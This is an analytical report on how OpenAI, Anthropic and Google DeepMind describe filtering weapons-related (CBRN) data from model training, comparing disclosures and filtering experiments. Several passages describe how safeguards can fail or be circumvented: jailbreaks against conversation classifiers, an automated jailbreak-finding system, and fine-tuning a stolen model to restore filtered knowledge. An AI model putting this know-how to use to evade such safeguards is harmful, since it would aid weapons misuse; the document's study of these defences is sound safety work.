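OpenAI published a second account of Astra's data, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training content on a standard form. The seven-page summary covers much that the system card leaves out. For instance, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and the material it crawled from the web dates from about March 2013 to May 2026. The most relevant sites include academic, research and patent repositories.

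The form also shows that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model. OpenAI therefore had to prepare a corpus for it and decide again what to filter out, so statements about GPT-4o's or o3's data do not necessarily apply to Astra.

OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It uses almost the same phrase for audio and video, and it mentions "safety filtering" for public datasets. "Safety" is as vague here as "harmful" is in the system cards. The filtering could remove CBRN content, or only pornography and hate speech.

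The form includes a specific question about removing illegal content. OpenAI answers that it screens for material illegal under EU law, and that its methods "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It works well for finding copies of known abuse images, but it would miss a weapons protocol that someone had reworded.

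OpenAI could use these tools, particularly the keyword rules and classifiers, to find weapons data. The answer doesn't show that it did, because most knowledge relevant to weapons is legal. A journal can legally publish a paper on growing a virus or on the mutations that help one spread, and libraries stock textbooks on the chemistry of toxic compounds. A small part may be illegal, such as instructions published to help terrorists. A developer could remove every illegal document and still train its model on nearly all the dual-use biology on the web.

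The form ends with an optional field for any other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". The form has no field for how much data a developer removed. That amount would be hard to interpret without knowing what the filter targeted, because the corpus is so large that removing just one token in 10,000 would amount to at least a billion tokens.

OpenAI has kept publishing cards since Astra's, and its *Deployment safety* page lists documents for GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra, among others. The Terra document is an addendum to the Astra card. If Terra builds on Astra's pretrained model, it has whatever filtering Astra had. OpenAI also states that the EU summary's disclosures on the types and quantities of training data cover later releases in Astra's lifecycle.

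### Less filtering or less description?

The shorter wording could mean that OpenAI now filters out less weapons data, or that it filters much as before and writes less about it.

OpenAI's data sections were a poor guide to its weapons filtering well before it shortened them. OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as belonging to the same family as o3, for which it had listed a CBRN filter three months earlier. The agent probably builds on o3's pretrained model, in which case it came from filtered data even though its card never mentions a filter. According to the gpt-oss card, OpenAI was still using GPT-4o's CBRN filters on new training data in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, yet GPT-5's data section gave sexual content as its only example of filtered content.

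The Astra sentence also omits things that OpenAI certainly or almost certainly still does. Earlier cards listed the sources of the training data, such as public web pages, partners and users. Astra's data section omits that list, though the EU summary shows that OpenAI still uses all of these sources. The section also no longer mentions removing sexual content involving minors. It is very hard to believe that OpenAI stopped doing this, especially since the EU summary describes screening for illegal material. Nor does the section mention the changes to pretraining data that OpenAI credits with improving Astra's alignment. The simplest explanation is that someone cut the section down to a sentence without singling out weapons.

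OpenAI may also have security reasons for writing less. It describes the safeguards section of the ChatGPT agent card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains "additional details that are not suitable for public disclosure", such as information useful to attackers. A precise list of what a model never learned might count as such information, since an attacker could use it to decide what to look up elsewhere. This would justify withholding the filter's criterion, but it is a much weaker reason for not saying whether there is a filter.

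There is still a reasonable case that OpenAI filters less than it used to. Its researchers concluded from the gpt-oss work that pretraining filtering offered no easy wins. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT agent was safe to release rests on safeguards added after pretraining, so it could drop the filter without revising the argument. It also has a commercial reason to keep biology in the training data. Through its trusted access program, OpenAI promises vetted customers detailed help with dual-use work, which a model can't give if a filter has removed the necessary knowledge.

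That last point is a strong argument against a broad filter but hardly one against a narrow filter. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI said it had removed data with "limited or no legitimate use", which closely matches the weaponization category in its later taxonomy, where even trusted customers don't get help. A filter limited to such material would remove almost no useful biology, and OpenAI already had the tools, so it had little to gain from switching the filter off.

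Test scores don't help decide between the two readings. Astra answered 84.8% of a set of WMDP questions correctly, and GPT-4.5, which had a filter, scored about the same on the biology part of the test.

On balance, the wording probably changed because OpenAI now gives less detail. That would explain everything that disappeared from the data section. A decision to stop filtering weapons data would explain none of it, because OpenAI had not named weapons in that section since GPT-4o. It is harder to tell whether Astra's own data went through a CBRN filter. OpenAI had the filters in August 2025 and no obvious reason to abandon them, so it is somewhat more likely than not that it used them or something similar. But it collected some of Astra's data as late as August 2026, a year after gpt-oss, and both the card's data section and the EU summary would still be accurate as written if it had left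 the filters out.

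## Anthropic's system cards from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 5.5

In a two-sentence note in a February 2026 report on catastrophic risk, Anthropic disclosed that it had removed some training data to lower dangerous capabilities. The training-data sections it has published for newer models cover filtering in one general sentence that doesn't mention weapons. OpenAI also discussed routine cleaning and weapons data separately, but several pages apart in the same card rather than in different documents.

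### One sentence with two openings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has a short section on training data. Much of it describes the company's web crawler, which follows site owners' instructions and doesn't access password-protected pages. Its one sentence on filtering mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

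Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text. Classification presumably means that a classifier sorted the documents, but Anthropic doesn't say by what criteria. The classifier could have detected weapons data, or only spam and pornography. OpenAI's data sections were also vague, but as late as March 2026 they included one example of unwanted content.

Anthropic had already used the phrase for Claude Opus 4.7. It repeated the phrase in the *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, and for three newer models on its Transparency Hub, a web page that summarizes its system cards (Anthropic, 2026). Only the words before the phrase differ.

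| Model | Date | How the sentence opens | Weapons data named in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | First half of 2026 | "Throughout the training process" | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | "Throughout the training process" | No |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | "In the course of its training" | No |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | "Throughout the training process" | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | "In the course of its training" | No |
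| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | "In the course of its training" | No |

The opening changed with Opus 5, and both versions were in use in September. The staff who write these sections most likely copy from two templates, so the change is not evidence about the filter. Both openings refer to training as a whole, so some of the cleaning could have happened after pretraining.

This sentence applies to the model being released, and in it Anthropic names a kind of method. That answers one of the six questions for a filtering statement and half of another. Anthropic doesn't state what the filter targets, what criterion it uses, how much data it removed or what effect the removal had.

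The training-data section is also incomplete. For Opus 5, it lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which follows the European Union's standard form, also lists chats and coding sessions from users who allowed their use, and physical texts that Anthropic acquired. Since the section omits whole sources of data, it could easily omit a weapons filter.

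The EU summary doesn't fill that gap. Asked how it removes illegal content, Anthropic cites measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Like OpenAI's answer to the same question, this covers only illegal material, and most weapons-related text is legal. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing. It gave the same answer about model dependencies, which suggests that Opus 5 isn't a modified version of an earlier model. If so, Anthropic had to decide afresh what to filter out of more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

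### The removal disclosed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for handling catastrophic risks. Under the policy's third version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models. In it, the company judges whether the safeguards around them are good enough.

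Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers two chemical and biological weapons threats: people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and better-resourced teams trying to create a new one. The section on the second threat includes a table of test results, mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Below the table, Anthropic notes that its "deliberate removal of some training data", carried out to make the model less dangerous, had "somewhat hampered" capabilities.

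Anthropic removed data to reduce risk. The data almost certainly concerned chemical weapons, biological weapons or both, because the note follows a table of biology tests in a section about those weapons, though it doesn't name them. Nothing in the note suggests that Anthropic also removed radiological or nuclear material.

By "training data", Anthropic probably means pretraining data, because removing data before pretraining is the more natural way to lower a capability and Anthropic had already tried it in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. The phrase could also mean that Anthropic dropped some biology exercises from a later stage of training. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the filter from the 2025 experiment for Opus 4.6.

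In the note, Anthropic gives no filtering criterion and no amount beyond "some". It claims an effect, which OpenAI does not do in any of its statements about its closed models, but it puts no number on "somewhat hampered". It describes no comparison with a model trained on the full data.

Judging by Opus 4.6's test results, Anthropic probably removed a narrow set of documents. In the section on known weapons, Anthropic reports that the model scored 48.3% on an image-based virology test, against 22.1% for human experts. In the section on new weapons, the model scored 0.603 on questions about engineering harmless biological agents, a stand-in for designing such weapons, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. A filter that had removed most of virology is unlikely to have left scores this high, but the effect could be larger on dangerous details that the tests avoid.

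Anthropic mentions the data removal as a caveat to its test results. Its argument that the risk from new weapons is low depends on Opus 4.6 not being capable enough to help create them. If the model falls short partly because of the missing data, the tests could understate how much it could help someone who stole its weights. Anthropic says it is plausible that "a sophisticated threat actor" could undo the removal with fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

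OpenAI was more hopeful when it released gpt-oss, arguing that restoring missing knowledge would be harder for an attacker than removing refusals. The two positions are compatible. To restore the knowledge, the attacker must find the dangerous texts and know which are worth training on, while removing refusals takes no expertise in biology. The filter would then defend well against an amateur with a stolen model but poorly against a state laboratory, which may already have the texts.

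It is unclear which models the note covers. That part of the report features Opus 4.6, but one row of the table uses a result from Opus 4.5, and Anthropic refers only to "model capabilities". The note also doesn't necessarily apply to Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, which came later. It would be odd for Anthropic to filter the data for Opus 4.6 and then stop as its models grew more capable, so it more likely than not still removes something. The general sentence in the training-data sections is compatible with Anthropic having continued or stopped.

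### The safeguards that Anthropic relies on

Anthropic sorts its models into tiers by the protection they need. ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) is the baseline, and ASL-3 is a stricter tier for models that may help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's published lists of the safeguards in each tier do not include a pretraining filter.

In the February report, Anthropic places Claude Opus 3, from the Claude 3 generation of 2024, in the lower tier with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. The baseline protections for these models are a usage policy, refusal training, checks on fine-tuning, and channels for reporting problems. In the item on fine-tuning, the phrase "data is filtered for harmfulness" refers to data in Anthropic's fine-tuning products, which customers use to adapt a finished model, not to pretraining data.

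The stricter tier began with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed it, but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the safeguards against misuse:

- Classifiers check each conversation as it happens and block dangerous answers.
- Slower classifiers look for successful jailbreaks afterwards.
- Anthropic pays outside researchers to find jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch for them on public forums and black markets.
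- When it learns of a jailbreak, it updates the classifiers.
- Vetted customers can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

The rest of the report is about security, mainly how Anthropic keeps the model weights from being stolen. Anthropic gave much the same list in February 2026, except that it had de-emphasized the slower classifiers, and again in the Opus 5 card in July. It repeats the main elements in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of safety goals that it updated in October. None of the goals in the public version concerns filtering weapons data.

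Anthropic withheld one item from the February list and marked the gap "redacted for public safety considerations". The withheld item is probably not the filter, because Anthropic would have had little reason to hide the filter there and then mention it twelve pages later. Anthropic also cut parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections, so the unpublished versions could treat filtering differently.

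There are sensible reasons to leave a pretraining filter off these lists. Anthropic can update a classifier within days of a new jailbreak, but it would have to pretrain a new model to change a pretraining filter. It also expects an attacker to need guidance over weeks or months. In the 2025 report, Anthropic says the ASL-3 measures aren't meant to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. Removing documents works much better against specific facts and protocols than against the general skill of troubleshooting an experiment.

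Classifiers also let Anthropic set different limits for different customers. The February report mentions a large life sciences company that can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the blocking classifiers, and a version of Claude for US officials with security clearances. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are a clearer example. Anthropic says they share the same weights, but Fable 5, the one for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Filtering the training data can't explain that difference, because anything removed would be missing from both models.

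A filter would help most when the classifiers fail or are absent, for instance after someone steals the model's weights. In its February report, Anthropic considers two versions of weight theft and relies on security to prevent both, without mentioning the data it removed from pretraining.

Deployment classifiers can also be left off by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its deployment classifiers for biological weapons (the "filters" in the headline) had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A pretraining filter would have kept working through those eleven months because its effect is part of the model.

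The classifiers may also become easier to beat. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with people who had been offered money to find them. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on each of eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic built the system to find weaknesses before others do, but a capable attacker might build something similar, which strengthens the case for limiting what the model knows.

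### How much Anthropic publishes about its classifiers

Anthropic explains its deployment classifiers in enough detail for another developer to imitate them. The main ones are Constitutional Classifiers. Staff write a "constitution" that sorts uses of Claude into three groups: prohibited, acceptable but close to a threat, and clearly harmless. A language model then produces sample conversations of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. In May 2025 the production classifiers covered only biological weapons. By July 2026, according to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also had classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no civilian use.

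Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest to get past an earlier version of its classifiers, which blocked questions about chemical weapons. Contestants had to get answers to eight such questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, and Anthropic estimates they needed 50 hours on average. The report explains that this result could overstate how well the production system resists attacks, because its classifiers are smaller and Anthropic tuned them to block fewer innocent conversations.

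Anthropic uses "filter" in two senses on its Transparency Hub. It first uses "filtering methods" for the cleaning of Sonnet 5.5's training data. A little further down, it says the model has "the same automated filters we used for Claude Opus 5", which check conversations to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Someone searching the page for "filter" and "biological" could mistake the second use for a statement that Anthropic had filtered biological weapons data out of pretraining.

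The same confusion could arise over nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed a nuclear classifier with national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. The classifier screens conversations with Claude, not training data.

A private company can't easily judge which nuclear information is dangerous, because much of it is secret. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list so that they could share it outside government. Anthropic turned it into a classifier and tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, since it couldn't hand over its users' chats. NNSA checked the results, and the two sides repeated the process to improve precision.

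In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole test set and 5.2% of the weapons prompts, so nearly three quarters of the set must have been about weapons.

Such conversations are much rarer in real use than in the test. If one conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attempt. A test with perhaps a hundred harmless prompts can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, even if it produces no false alarms.

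The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from members of Anthropic's testing team, who didn't know it was running.

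| | Removal of training data | Constitutional Classifiers | Nuclear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Dangerous capabilities" | Biological weapons at first, later some chemical ones | Nuclear weapons |
| Method | Not given | Language model trained on sample conversations in three categories | Classifier based on NNSA's list of warning signs |
| Reported result | Capabilities "somewhat hampered" | Four of 339 contestants answered all eight questions (earlier version) | 94.8% of weapons prompts caught |
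| Reported weakness | Fine-tuning could plausibly undo it | Testers found a few effective jailbreaks | False alarms over current events |

Secrecy may explain some of this difference, as it may for OpenAI. But Anthropic reports its classifiers' categories, methods and error rates without publishing the most sensitive parts of the constitution, and it could describe a pretraining filter the same way. Publishing the filter's recall would help an attacker very little.

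Anthropic could also use NNSA's list as a good starting point for a nuclear pretraining filter, because it came from people who know which details matter. Anthropic would have to adapt the list, since a physics paper, unlike a conversation, gives no clues to its reader's intentions. Anthropic mentions no plan to do this, and offers the approach to other developers only as a way to monitor conversations.

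## Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment

In August 2025, six months before Anthropic disclosed that it had removed some training data, Chen and colleagues at the company gave a much fuller account of a weapons filter in a post on its Alignment Science blog. They explained how they chose a classifier for CBRN content, gave the threshold above which they removed documents, and measured how much less the resulting models knew. In its system cards for Claude, Anthropic refers only generally to "data cleaning and filtering methods."

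### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues tried five ways of scoring documents, two of them in two versions:

- A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model trained on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text. It belongs to the same family as the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic uses to check conversations.
- A prompted classifier is a general model with written instructions. Here the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the instructions were a "constitution" describing CBRN harm. The two versions emphasized different aspects of it.
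- The holdout-loss method compares two models, one ordinary and one specialized in harmful CBRN text. If the specialized model predicts a document much better than the ordinary one, the document probably contains similar material. The researchers specialized the model either by fine-tuning it or by putting harmful documents in its prompt.
- FastText is a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. It costs orders of magnitude less to run than even the small language model.
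- A list of named CBRN entities is cheaper still. A document's score depends on how densely the names occur in it.

The team had no labeled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. A version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

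The researchers then compared F1 scores for every method except the list of names, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is closer to the lower of the two. For example, a classifier with perfect precision that finds only half of the harmful documents has an F1 of 0.67, below the 0.75 average of its precision and recall.

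The best prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Scanning a whole pretraining corpus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned model.

Both scores probably overstate how well the classifiers work on real data. One model wrote all the test documents as answers to exam questions, whereas a real corpus includes journal papers, forum posts and lecture notes. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the real documents that their filter had flagged, and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove. This is decent evidence of precision but no evidence of recall, because the samples couldn't include documents the classifier had missed.

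### Training models in pairs

To measure the filter's effect, Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model would have had less text to learn from, which could have lowered its scores regardless of what the removed documents were about.

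A filter's effect is hard to judge without such a pair. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans) out of its training data. Nobody knows how much this filter achieved, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed with those genomes.

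### How a fall of 2.9 points becomes 33%

Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the headline result for one of them, 0.939. At that threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they first subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 points |
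| Margin above 25% | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |

The 33% relative reduction is the fall in accuracy divided by the original margin over guessing (2.9 ÷ 8.7). Accuracy itself fell by just under 9% of its original value. A fall of a third would have brought it to about 22%, which is worse than guessing.

Subtracting the guesses is sensible. Suppose a model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks one of the four options at random. A model that scores 33.7% then answers about 12% of the questions without guessing, and one that scores 30.8% answers about 8%. The filter would have cut that share by a third, but the share was small even without the filter.

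Each accuracy has a reported error of ±0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the 33% reduction has an error of about ±6 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be pure noise. It might still be somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold from several and don't mention retesting it on a new pair of models. Picking among noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect.

The bigger problem is that the unfiltered model was weak, scoring only 33.7%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and GPT-4.5 scored about 85% on them. The unfiltered model seems to have barely begun to learn this material, so the experiment can't show how much a filter would take away from a model that would otherwise learn most of it.

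Chen and colleagues filtered for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but WMDP, the test they used, doesn't cover radiological or nuclear weapons. They label their results "CBRN", which suggests that they left out WMDP's many cybersecurity questions, but they don't say so. If they included those questions, the filter's effect on the biology and chemistry questions was presumably larger than 2.9 points.

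### A better classifier that made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues also tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with the list of named entities, but this didn't consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. They suggest that the classifier was already catching most documents containing those names.

Anthropic had more reason to expect an improvement from adding the prompted classifier as a second step, since that classifier had the highest F1 score. Instead, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

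The researchers offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, so the F1 scores may have predicted performance on the actual corpus poorly. The boundary between harmful and harmless text may also be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labeled examples. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test either.

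The slight rise could also be noise. If the second step cleared some of the documents that the first had flagged, the combined filter removed less than the first step alone would have, and a filter that removes too little should have roughly no effect.

Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason not to judge a filter by its classifier's accuracy. The prompted classifier looked like the best tool available on the synthetic documents, and Chen and colleagues found out otherwise only because they trained models on the filtered data. A developer that reported only an F1 of 0.96 would have given the public a true but misleading account of the filter.

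### The cost to other abilities

A filter for weapons data is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, so Chen and colleagues tested those subjects separately with science questions from MMLU. They found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its harm there, but that science scores did not drop significantly with the filter set at 0.939.

The researchers measured performance on code and prose by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Filtering didn't appear to hurt performance on either, or the overall MMLU score. The mathematics results were noisier. Filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others, with no significant drop at 0.939. There is no obvious reason why removing weapons text would improve a model's mathematics, so these swings are probably due to chance.

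A finding of "no significant drop" doesn't rule out a small drop. If the models were as weak at science as they were on WMDP, they had little scientific knowledge to lose, and the filter might have removed useful papers without a visible effect on the scores. A stronger model would be a better test of both the damage and the benefit of filtering.

### What Chen and colleagues leave out

Chen and colleagues name weapons data, the method, the threshold and the measured effect, which makes this the most complete account of a filter that Anthropic has published. Four important details are missing:

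- They describe the models as "medium" in size but give no number of parameters.
- They don't say what share of the data the filter removed.
- They don't publish the full definition of harm behind the filter. For an example of a constitution, they refer readers to an earlier paper on Constitutional Classifiers.
- They don't say whether Anthropic used the filter for any released Claude model.

The missing share matters because outsiders can't work it out from the threshold. A score has meaning only for the classifier that produced it, so without Anthropic's classifier, they can't tell whether a threshold of 0.939 removed one document in 10,000 or one in 20. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their own classifier at just 0.0105 and removed only about 5% of the documents in a late stage of training. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced that to about 2%.

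Security could justify withholding the definition, but not the size of the models or the share of data removed. O'Brien and colleagues, who work outside the large companies, suggest that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their pretraining. Those are more likely reasons for omitting the two numbers.

### Two open studies

O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in the same month as Anthropic's post. Early in 2026, Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, published *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Both teams filtered for a stand-in for weapons knowledge, which allowed them to be more open about their filtering.

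| | Chen and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | "Medium" | 6.9 billion parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Target | CBRN weapons | Biology related to biothreats | Medicine |
| How they define the target | Unpublished constitution | Papers that specialists had labeled | List of included and excluded topics |
| Share removed | Not given | 8.42% of pretraining documents (strictest filter) | 18% of documents flagged (document filter) |

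O'Brien and colleagues also report that their list of 6,178 terms caught about 98% of the target documents in a test set, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on target, depending on the test set. Their model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% when they filtered with this list alone. When they had a classifier check the flagged documents in the late stage of training, the score barely changed.

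O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, wrote that Anthropic's experiment had "similar results" to his own team's. Whether that is true depends on which numbers one compares. Applying Chen and colleagues' calculation to *Deep Ignorance* gives the following:

| Study and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Raw fall | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 points | 33% |
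| O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP biology | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 points | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 points | All of it |

The absolute drop in score in *Deep Ignorance* is more than four times Anthropic's, but the relative drops are much closer because O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model started from a higher score. They trained that model until it scored above 50% on the biology questions, so that there would be knowledge for filtering to remove.

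For the last row, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They dropped questions that don't work this way, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The strictest filter removed the model's entire margin above chance on this test, while the same kind of filter removed less than half of the margin on the ordinary test.

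Much of the difference probably arises because models can guess some answers from the options alone. The filtered model still correctly answered 49% of the questions that other models could guess this way. Subtracting 25% for chance is only right if a model without the knowledge guesses at random, and this one evidently didn't. The same may have happened in Anthropic's experiment, in which case 33% understates how much knowledge the filter removed.

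### Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning, leaving that to future work. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their own filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the biology they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the model's weights). The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered model. According to O'Brien and colleagues' review of earlier work, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps.

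Their filter's effect also survived fine-tuning for an innocent purpose. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training safeguard, but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance and don't claim that a filter could withstand unlimited training on good data. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing cost wouldn't stop anyone. They think the obstacle is finding the right texts. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Anthropic likewise thinks a sophisticated attacker could plausibly undo the effects of its data filtering.

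The team suggests that a developer of a closed model could give vetted customers access to a database of dual-use biology, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Everyone else would get the model alone. This arrangement would answer a common commercial objection to filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* used text-only models that had no training as chat assistants and are weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, so the paper doesn't show whether filtering gets easier or harder as models grow. It does show that paired experiments are affordable. All of the pretraining runs were covered by a computing contract worth $476,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

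### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford did vary the size of their models. They chose medicine as the target because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They compared filtering whole documents, as the other two teams had done, with filtering only the medical tokens.

Their headline figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. To calculate it, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted how well each predicted medical text against its training compute. They then measured how well a filtered model predicted the same text and used the plot to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The most strongly filtered model had used about 7,000 times that amount, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

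The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. The models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so calculating it seems to require extrapolating well below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained. But other tests support the general conclusion. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores on non-medical subjects hardly changed, apart from a small loss in biology with token filtering.

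The gap between the two methods comes from how medical text is distributed. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter has to either leave in many medical passages or remove a lot of other text. Only half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. Weapons knowledge is much rarer than medical knowledge and may be less scattered, in which case token filtering would have a smaller advantage for weapons data.

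Two further results matter for developers that combine a filter with other safeguards:

- Timing makes a large difference. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective. A statement that a developer filtered data at some point during training therefore leaves out something important.
- Document filtering interfered with refusal training. The researchers taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while the models with token filtering told them apart far better.

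### What happens in a larger model

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew. A larger unfiltered model makes better use of the medical text in its data, so removing that text has a greater effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites this result as the most relevant evidence on how filtering scales. If the trend continues, filtering would be more effective for closed developers, whose models are far larger than any in these studies.

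The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. They call this possible reversal "U-shaped" scaling. Their fine-tuning tests also give a slight reason for concern, because larger models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute to recover their medical knowledge.

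In *DETER*, a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. *DETER* measured how well the model predicted medical text, which probably depends partly on vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models could answer questions. A model could learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learned the facts in them.

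This evidence is not enough to apply the 33% reduction to a current Claude model. If a frontier model scored 85% on WMDP without a filter, losing a third of its margin above chance would lower its score to 65%. The actual score could be lower if the filter's effect grows with model size, or close to 85% if a model that large can piece together the missing knowledge from the dual-use science that the filter leaves in.

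## Google DeepMind's Gemini model cards and technical reports

Google DeepMind has said it filters its training data for safety since the first Gemini model in 2023. Its filtering statements for Gemini 1.0, 2.5 and 3 Pro don't mention CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which OpenAI named in its GPT-4o card. Google came closest in the Gemini 1.0 report, where it said it filtered according to content policies, one of which covers guidance on making weapons. In November 2025 it listed pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material as examples of the harmful content it filters out.

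### How the wording changed

Google's technical report for Gemini 1.0, *Gemini* (2023), briefly describes how the company filters pretraining data. Google applies quality filters to all its datasets, using simple rules and classifiers, and also filters for safety "to remove harmful content based on our policies". The report doesn't name the tools used for safety filtering, which could be a classifier, a list of terms or something else.

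The last four words of that phrase may be a later addition. A copy of the section on HackerNoon, a technology site, ends the sentence at "harmful content". The current version of the report calls Google's chatbot Gemini, but the chatbot was still called Bard in December 2023, so Google has revised the report at least once since then.

Later in the report, Google says it filters training data for "high-risk content", such as dangerous images, before every stage of training. The aim is to keep the model from producing such content unprompted, which differs from keeping it from learning dangerous information. A filter designed to prevent unprompted output would remove material that nobody wants to see in an answer, but could easily leave in a dry laboratory protocol.

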